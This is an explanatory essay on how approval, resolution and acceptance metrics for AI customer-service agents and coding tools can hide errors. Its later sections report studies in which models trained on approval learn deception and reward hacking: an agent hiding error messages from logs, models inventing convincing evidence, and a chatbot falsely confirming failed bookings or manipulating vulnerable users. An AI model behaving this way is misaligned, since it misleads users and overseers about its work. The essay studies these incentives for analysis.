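More AI companies are charging by outcome, although most don't. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite an investor's survey in which 23% of companies building AI products did so, up from 18% six months earlier.

### What the billing rule rewards

The complaint formula also applies to these bills if "complaining" means asking again or asking for a person. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 customers and gets 200 answers wrong. Half of those 200 customers notice, and 60% of the ones who notice ask again. Of the 800 customers with correct answers, 10% also ask again because they want more detail. In total, 140 people ask again and 860 leave quietly. At $0.99 for each customer who leaves quietly, and assuming none of them returns later, the business pays $851.40, including $138.60 for the 140 who left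 with wrong answers.

If the seller then halves the number of errors, 880 customers leave quietly and its income rises by $19.80. If it makes as many errors as before, but customers notice only a quarter of them instead of half, 890 leave quietly and its income rises by $29.70. The rule doesn't distinguish between these changes, and with these numbers the seller earns more from the harmful one. Nothing here suggests that any seller sets out to make errors harder to notice.

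### The sellers' defence

Sellers point out that the usual alternative, charging for every conversation, is worse for the buyer. Intercom's *Pricing AI agents*, which draws on the company's interviews with buyers, reports that none of them wanted to pay for every conversation whether or not the agent helped. Charging by resolution gives the seller a reason to improve the product and lets a business compare the cost of an AI answer with that of a human one. This is a fair argument, since the seller earns nothing under these terms when the agent visibly fails.

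Counting only confirmed resolutions would instead undercount successes, because people seldom thank a chatbot and many who leave without replying got what they came for.

The sellers have also added checks. Intercom cancels Fin's charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It introduced this in May 2025, according to a customer's forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). Intercom also charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. That seems right, because the customer hasn't had an answer.

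The refund depends on the customer returning to the same conversation, so a customer who gives up on the chat and phones the business the next day wouldn't trigger it. Another forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises the case of people who come back some other way. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a business asked for a measure of how many customers get in touch again after an assumed resolution, and the company now lists that request as released. The same post notes that a customer may confirm an answer in good faith and later find out it was wrong. Neither a refund nor a recontact rate catches that error unless the customer comes back.

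Zendesk's check can catch failures visible in the text, such as an answer to a different question. It is less able to catch plausible but false answers, because the model judges the conversation and may have no way to look up the customer's order or the current returns policy. Intercom tested a similar idea on buyers. Some loved it. One asked, "How do I know the second AI isn't just agreeing with the first?"

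When a business disputes its bill, Salesforce offers it the full transcripts so it can check that Salesforce applied the billing rules correctly. But those rules cover only what happened in the conversation, so Salesforce can apply them correctly even when the customer left with a wrong answer.

### How many resolutions are false?

No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how many assumed resolutions are false. Some businesses that use Fin have complained that the number is high. One wrote in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* that many of its conversations marked as assumed resolved were not, usually when the question was complex or personal, but it gave no count.

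A reported resolution rate can depend heavily on how silence is counted. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović analyzed 29,003 conversations handled by her company, Outlearn, a rival seller. Its AI agent closed 45.9% of them, and 5.7% went to a person. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting those as resolved would raise Outlearn's rate from 45.9% to 94.3%. Fin advertises an average resolution rate of 76%.

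Outlearn has an interest in making its competitors' figures look inflated, and Jovanović concedes that its agent may be worse than theirs. Outlearn's stricter count still includes any conversation that the agent closed without human help, whether or not its answers were correct. Jovanović also checked the public pages of twelve sellers in September 2026. Ten advertised a resolution rate, only three of those defined a resolution, and none stated how many conversations the rate covered.

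Surveys give very different figures for how often customers get their issues resolved. In NewtonX (2026), 24% of 2,000 consumers said AI alone had resolved their issue. In another survey, reported by Business Journal Daily, 88% of 1,000 American consumers said their issue was resolved, but this includes cases that a person finished. Sellers of customer-service software were behind both surveys. Consumers can report only what they believe, so these surveys would count an issue as resolved even if the customer had accepted a wrong answer.

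A customer's quick exit may be a sign that the AI agent failed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that simulated customers with complaints tended to break off earlier when the agent was weaker. This is only a hint, because real customers may behave differently.

Real customers often come back after more than a day. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In 43% of cases, the customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days, so the end of a chat doesn't always mean the matter is over. The 43% isn't a failure rate for AI, because human workers handled most of these chats and some customers were probably just asking about progress.

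The study was also a randomised experiment in which some workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple cases, while the others handled every chat themselves. The agent had little effect on how often customers came back, but it substantially lowered their ratings in the chats it was eligible to take. A company that looked only at how often customers came back would have missed the drop in ratings. However, only 17% of chats received a rating, and customers may have marked the agent down for being a machine rather than for being wrong.

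Expert reviewers can find errors whether or not the customer noticed them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes T-Tech's test of a new AI agent for questions about its referral programme. Customers were randomly assigned to the new agent or the company's older scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Because a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one, repeat contact within 48 hours was tracked separately, and it was 28.9% for the new agent and 34.1% for the old bot. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations they checked, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's.

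All three measures improved here, so the closure rate correctly showed which system was better. In an earlier trial, in which Stoianov and colleagues compared several candidates, it was a poor guide to how much better one system was than another. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, closed 82.2% of conversations without a human, and reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of those they checked. The version T-Tech chose was trained with rewards for claims backed by the company's own records. It closed only slightly more conversations, 84.4%, but its critical error rate was 0.9%, less than a third as high.

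## What do acceptance and retention figures for AI-written code measure?

Companies that make coding tools can measure more than companies that sell customer-service agents. They can log whether a programmer accepts suggested code and whether it is still there ten minutes later. The business that owns the code can also see whether colleagues approved it and whether anyone later removed it. But code with an error that nobody notices can count as a success on every one of these measures.

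### From suggestion to repair

Suppose a programmer at the company that makes the shop owner's accounting program needs a function to calculate a tax deadline, which falls 30 days after the end of each quarter. A coding assistant suggests code that adds one calendar month instead. This gives the right date for the quarters ending in March, June and September (date software usually turns the non-existent 31 April into 30 April). For the quarter ending on 31 December, it gives 31 January, a day late.

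The tool logs a suggestion as shown when it appears on the screen, and as accepted when the programmer presses a key to insert it. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept. They often decide within seconds, before running the code.

Persistence measures whether the accepted code is still in the file after a set time. The programmer has no reason to change the deadline function, so it persists.

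She then puts her work into a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. A colleague approves it and she merges it. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged, and it mainly measures how often reviewers found no reason to stop a change.

After the merge, somebody can undo the change or repair it with another. A repair is much better evidence of an error than a rejected suggestion, which may only have been badly timed. But nobody is likely to repair this function before February, when customers start getting penalty notices, and the tool's log will have recorded the suggestion as a success long before then.

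### What GitHub compared acceptance with

The acceptance rate became a common measure with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues matched Copilot's usage logs with about 2,000 survey responses. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was unchanged after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. They reasoned that users who accept code and then delete it have wasted time both reading and removing it.

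Acceptance was more closely related than persistence to how productive users felt, but the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounted for about 6% of the variation. Ziegler and colleagues recommended it for coarse monitoring and noted that it also varied with the programming language and the time of day. Persistence over ten minutes was a weaker predictor than persistence over 30 seconds. They suggested this was because users soon see accepted code as part of the program and no longer connect it with Copilot.

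Nobody in this study checked whether the accepted code was correct. GitHub had evidence that acceptance correlated with how productive users felt, which is useful to a company that wants satisfied customers. A company that chooses between models by acceptance rate, or trains on it, favours code that programmers like at first sight. Whether that code also helps them depends on how well they can judge the tool's effect on their work.

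### Programmers who felt faster

In short trials with a set task, AI has usually made programmers faster. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), for example, describes a trial of Copilot in which programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlled experiments on isolated tasks have found gains of 21% to 56%.

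METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, got a very different result when people worked on their own projects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

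The trial had so few participants that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For anyone who relies on user signals, the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured matters more. They knew their projects well and had done the work themselves, yet they were wrong about whether the tool had saved them time. The trial didn't test acceptance rates, but it is a good reason not to treat a measure that tracks how productive people feel as a measure of real benefit.

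In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer AI tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues call its data an unreliable signal. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

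These missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall gain of 6% and reaches 20% after adjusting for the missing people and tasks, using values deliberately chosen to favour a large gain. The slowdown of early 2025 therefore probably doesn't describe newer tools.

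People's own estimates are still much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

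The survey has no measured times to compare with these claims, and METR knows of no study except its 2025 trial that has both for the same people. So the 40-point gap may be larger or smaller with today's tools.

METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), doesn't rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the pilot compares one model with another, it doesn't show how much either helps over working without AI.

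### When users approve in bulk

Acceptance was fairly clear-cut when a coding tool suggested a few lines and waited for a keypress. A coding agent edits whole files, runs commands and can prepare a complete pull request. It may ask for permission first, but users can often approve many edits with one click or allow a type of action in advance. A log could then show 200 approved edits from a user who read only three of them. Approval in that case reflects how much the user trusts the agent and gives little information about any single edit.

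He and colleagues faced this change when they studied a software company whose programmers moved from one tool to another. They counted a programmer as using the older tool, Cursor, in any month when the programmer accepted at least one line of code from it. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they counted any month when the agent wrote code or the company paid for its use.

Such spending measures continued use, and it can grow much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose about 1.7-fold.

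People also keep using agents that often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete internal research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher's daily use of the agents still rose by 62% between September and October. That makes sense if a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time and is easy to spot, but it means heavy use is poor evidence of a low error rate.

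The choice of measure can also greatly change the apparent benefit. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub users by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that edit code alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. A company could truthfully advertise the increase in lines of code, which is 37 times the increase in releases. The researchers attributed the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process.

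### Why code is the favourable case

Errors in code are found faster than errors in most other AI output. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Reviewers can object before the code is merged, and crashes are easy to notice. A developer can learn from these signals without waiting for a user to complain.

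The December error could get past all of them. The code follows the rules of the language and doesn't crash, and a reviewer who tries the March quarter gets the right date. Errors in edge cases, meaning unusual inputs that need different treatment, often go unnoticed because people tend to try ordinary inputs first.

A test catches the error only if someone thinks to include a December date. If the programmer asks the assistant to write the tests too, the assistant may check only that the function returns a date, so almost any date would pass. Or it might include December but calculate the expected answer with the same one-month rule, so the wrong answer would pass. In both cases, the company's records would show that the function was tested and passed.

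Security holes can survive because the program works as its ordinary users want. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Microsoft data tool, where Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a table name supplied by the user. The query works with a normal name, but an attacker could enter one containing extra database commands. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

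### How many defects are still there later?

Liu and colleagues found that example while tracking defects in AI-written code over time. They collected 302,579 commits, or saved changes, from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit carried a visible trace of one of five coding assistants. They ran static analysis, which looks for known bad patterns without running the program, on the code before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the AI if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the issue was still in the latest version of the project.

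About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. About 89% of the issues were "code smells" such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Another 28,931 could make the program fail, and 22,687 concerned security. The issues that could cause failures came from only 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 each.

Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If people kept removing issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would remain. It seems more likely that people remove most issues fairly early and leave the rest, although projects that adopted AI early may also differ from later ones.

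AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

The 22.7% is approximate. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms and about 15% were tracked incorrectly. An issue can also disappear because someone deletes the surrounding code for another reason, so not all of the other 77% were deliberately fixed. Because the study covers only AI commits, it can't show whether people working without AI would have left fewer defects behind.

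These defects were also relatively easy to find, since anyone could have run the same free analysis tools. The tools can detect an undefined variable, but they wouldn't flag the December error, because adding a month to a date is normal code. The researchers excluded test files, so their figures don't cover tests that check nothing. Errors that can only be noticed with knowledge of tax rules probably survive longer than the ones in this study, but the study can't show how much longer.

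Even an error that stops a program can go unfixed for weeks. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting data from websites, an AI agent called Devin used an undefined variable, which caused an error whenever that part of the code ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

Other research on the long-term effects is mixed. Liu et al. cite a study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor, in which work sped up temporarily but the code became more complex and stayed that way. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which programmers later extended code written with AI help, and researchers found no sign that it was harder to maintain.

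### Twice as many pull requests, and about as many reverts per change

The company that He and colleagues studied makes business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. In their main estimate, AI increased output about 1.5-fold, while total output per active programmer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the programmers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

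| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active programmer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which slightly understates the decline, because the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

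One interpretation is that code quality held up. Pull requests labelled as AI-written merged as often as others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and needed no more rounds of revision. In the two weeks after one merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that human reviewers used to catch.

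The other interpretation is that people were catching a smaller share of the errors. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Together with the table, these figures suggest that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review. Bug fixes per programmer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per programmer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones written by AI.

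Code review is declining more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

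An invented example shows how a flat revert rate fits both interpretations. A company merges 1,000 changes, 10% of them are defective, and people notice and revert half of the defective ones. That makes 50 reverts, or 5% of changes. The company then merges 2,000 changes with AI, 15% of them are defective, and people notice and revert only a third of those. That makes 100 reverts, which is still 5%, but the number of defective changes left in the code has grown from 50 to 200.

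He and his colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. That seems right. Programmers tend to revert a change quickly if it takes the whole service down, however little review it received, so the steady revert rate is decent evidence that such failures didn't become much more common per change. It is very weak evidence about errors like the one in the deadline function, which would give nobody a reason to revert the change before February.

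## Why can training on user approval make errors harder to notice?

Ratings and acceptance figures can mislead a developer about its model. Training the model on them can also make it worse, because training favours answers that users approve of, including wrong answers whose errors nobody notices.

### How ratings become a reward signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

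chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because it would cost too much to have people rate every answer written during training.

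Each thumbs rating applies to one answer rather than a pair, so these ratings need a different method, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the chatbot directly on answers labelled good or bad.

Training on user approval doesn't check answers against the facts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it predicts what looks good to people, not whether the problem was solved. He added that developers can't run RLHF for long before the chatbot starts to game the reward model.

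### Fewer errors or less noticeable ones

Suppose users mark down every error they notice and approve of everything else. As before, *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors that users notice. Users then approve of all the correct answers, 1 − *e*, and of the wrong answers whose errors they miss, *e* × (1 − *d*). Added together, these give the approval rate:

approval = 1 − *e* × *d*

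Halving *d* therefore raises approval exactly as much as halving *e*. In an invented example, one model has an error rate of 20% and users notice half of its errors, so its approval score is 0.90. Another has an error rate of 30%, but users notice only a fifth of its errors, so it scores higher, at 0.94. Out of 1,000 answers, users accept 100 wrong ones from the first model and 240 from the second.

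Training can repeat this mistake thousands of times, where a developer comparing two finished models can make it only once. Each time, training favours the version of an answer that scores slightly higher. A wrong answer might score higher if it sounds more confident or leaves out a figure that the user could have checked, so *d* can fall even if nobody intends it.

If users noticed every error, the approval rate would be 1 − *e*, where *e* is the error rate, and only greater accuracy would raise it. When users miss some errors, a model can also gain approval by making its errors harder to notice. How far the share of noticed errors falls depends on what the model can most easily change. If it can learn to get more answers right, training on approval rewards that too, and errors become rarer. But if a question is too hard for the model, it may only be able to improve how the answer looks.

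### When people see only part of what the model did

The formula treats *d* as a single number and doesn't explain why people miss errors. One reason is that they can't see everything the model did. For example, ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing all the web pages the chatbot consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In one model, an evaluator sees a partial record of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work by its expected value given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as accurate, so it trains the agent to make its work look good to the evaluator.

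Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both measured against the behaviour that would be best if the evaluator saw everything:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's work looks better than the best behaviour would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but the work itself is worse, because the agent spends too much effort on proving what it did.

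They prove that at least one of these must occur when three conditions hold: what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness; the behaviour that RLHF rates highest is not truly the best; and the truly best behaviour does not also get the top rating from RLHF.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver for 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. The assumptions here are that the CUDA installation works half the time and that the evaluator would deduct one more point for a hidden failure.

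If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing it. Assume the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely. A hidden failure is worth −5 points in total and stopping is worth 1, so the evaluator rates this log at −2. A failure that appears in the log is rated −4, so hiding it raises the rating by two points.

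| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third option, although the second is truly better. With these values, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than about 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. Moderate suspicion isn't enough to change this, because a visible failure always receives the full penalty.

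Too much suspicion from the evaluator causes overjustification. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent requests a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that the installation succeeded when there is no message, RLHF favours requesting the log anyway. But if the evaluator is too ready to assume success, RLHF favours skipping the installation.

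Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. It found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where standard RLHF did not, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the hidden-error case with the evaluator evenly divided, the agent still hid the error. The method also requires exact knowledge of what the evaluator believes, which was possible here only because the evaluator was simulated.

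The proof shows which behavior the training rewards, but not how often real training produces it. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's habits. An evaluator who knew them exactly and reasoned perfectly would rate the agent correctly on average. Real users may learn from bad experiences to distrust a log with no error messages, but few will know a new model's habits that well.

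### An experiment with human evaluators, and a dispute about it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on people. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The researchers had correct answers for the questions and full sets of tests for the programs.

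The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One imitated human judgements of similar answers, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had no large set of human judgements to train on. In a trial run, evaluators had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

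| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these cases. If we count every wrong answer that people didn't approve as a noticed error, *d* fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, from 53% to 30% in the second and from 70% to 52% in the third. These values are somewhat too high, because unsure evaluators also count as not approving.

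The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test. The program written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

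Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness itself. Accuracy then rose, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the errors more convincing.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may come from major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

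The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect would be in a commercial product. Evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but properly run RLHF might not have produced a model that misled them so often. But one corrected experiment can't rule out the effect elsewhere, and Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

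### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Carroll had earlier helped lead a study of this incentive in chatbots trained on users' ratings, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers used KTO to train the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ratings for the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

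The researchers built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points. In one, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users rated the chatbot before they could have found out that the booking had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if there had been no error, or tried to talk them out of booking.

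In other conversations, about therapy, politics and risky decisions, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to, and to agree strongly with whatever political view they held. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their personality and behave badly only with them. A developer that tested the chatbot on typical users could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained chatbots no worse than the original.

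Two attempted fixes had limited success. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using AI models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results depend heavily on the simulated users. The researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour to earn good ratings, and they call one of their setups unrealistic. So the study shows that a model can learn through training to exploit such ratings, but not how many real users give them. The booking example is the most convincing because it could fool even users who aren't gullible, as long as they can't see what the tool returned. Evidence from real users has to come from live products, such as ChatGPT, which had a sycophantic update in April 2025.

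### Does training on real users' reactions help?

Two research groups have trained models on reactions in public chat logs, with different results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used implicit feedback from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They first used KTO to train the models to favour answers that users had liked over ones they had disliked. This helped Mistral on most measures, but Vicuna hardly improved on short questions and got worse on harder ones.

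Another experiment used what the user had said. For example, if a user complained that an answer lacked detail, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote a new answer that addressed the complaint, and the small model learned to imitate it. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints.

Complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by people. Vicuna scored 6.09 before it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to WildChat prompts. It then scored 6.38 if GPT-4o-mini had written the answers without seeing the users' complaints, and 6.86 if GPT-4o-mini had seen them. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, scores were higher with the complaints than without them in three and almost identical in the fourth.

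On WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users, using the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons. Vicuna's score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 after training on answers written without the complaint, but fell to 23.4 after training on answers that used it. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. GPT-4 assigned all these scores, so they reflect its judgment of quality, not verified correctness.

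Part of the problem was finding the feedback. Liu and colleagues checked their automatic labels against complete human annotations and found that GPT-4o-mini had detected only 36% of the user messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it labelled as feedback, 61% actually contained any. Even genuine praise could be misleading, since some users praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests it should have refused.

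Peng and colleagues got better results by filtering the reactions more carefully. They used the larger model gpt-oss-120b to sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat by satisfaction, and discarded those that remained neutral. That left about 186,000 rated answers, which they used to train a reward model, WildReward, to predict satisfaction on a four-point scale.

The filter also corrected 572 labels from cases where users had complained about a proper refusal. In tests where a refusal was the right response to a sensitive request, the smaller version of WildReward chose correctly 90.4% of the time with these corrections and 28.5% without them. A few hundred mistaken ratings can evidently distort a reward model if they all concern the same kind of answer.

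The larger version of WildReward scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model ranks a factual answer above a more attractive wrong one. The best of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%. WildReward did worse than most of them on RewardBench, a more general test, where it scored 86.0% and the best model scored 95.1%.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned to prefer the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. On Arena Hard, where an AI model compares answers, its score rose from 55.7% to 63.5%. Training on answers written in advance produced almost no gain, so the training method may also explain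 some of the difference from Liu's results.

This is good evidence against the view that training on user reactions must make a model less accurate. One possible explanation is that users notice different errors. If a few accountants object to wrong tax deadlines, a reward model can learn to give similar answers lower scores, even for users who would have accepted them. This explanation also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model.

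But a reward model can't learn this way about errors that nobody notices, because users don't complain about them and filtering out unfair complaints doesn't add the missing ones. The researchers also didn't test whether people found the trained chatbot's remaining errors harder to spot. The higher mathematics score doesn't settle that question, because accuracy can rise while *d* falls.

### Adding checks of correctness

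Developers can change the reward signal, most directly by rewarding correctness as well as user approval. T-Tech did something similar by rewarding its customer-service agent for claims backed by the company's own records.

In the invented example, suppose an expert checks a random tenth of the answers used in training and finds every error in them, and the developer replaces the users' ratings of those answers with the expert's verdicts. The worse model still scores higher, at about 0.92 compared with 0.89 for the better one. To reverse this, the developer would have to check about 29% of answers, or keep checking a tenth but penalise each error the expert finds about four times as heavily as one that a user marks down.

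Checks work best when there is a definite answer. Developers can check a tax deadline against an official table, but not whether the shop owner should hire an accountant. Automated checks can also miss errors, as the two simple programming tests did. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their question-answering model only for choosing the right option, its explanations remained generally unconvincing because the model got no reward for explaining itself well.

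### Waiting before asking for a rating

Users may notice more errors if they rate an answer after seeing its consequences. A passenger who is asked to rate the answer at the airport will know that the booking doesn't exist. If waiting raised *d* to 80% for both models in the invented example, the better one would score 0.84 and the worse one 0.76, so the ranking would be right.

Waiting to collect ratings until users have seen the consequences of an answer slows training, and some users will never return to give a rating. *RLHS* (2025) proposes avoiding the wait by simulating those consequences. But a simulation can reveal an error only if it gets the consequences right. If the simulator used the same wrong tax deadline as the chatbot, it wouldn't predict a penalty notice.

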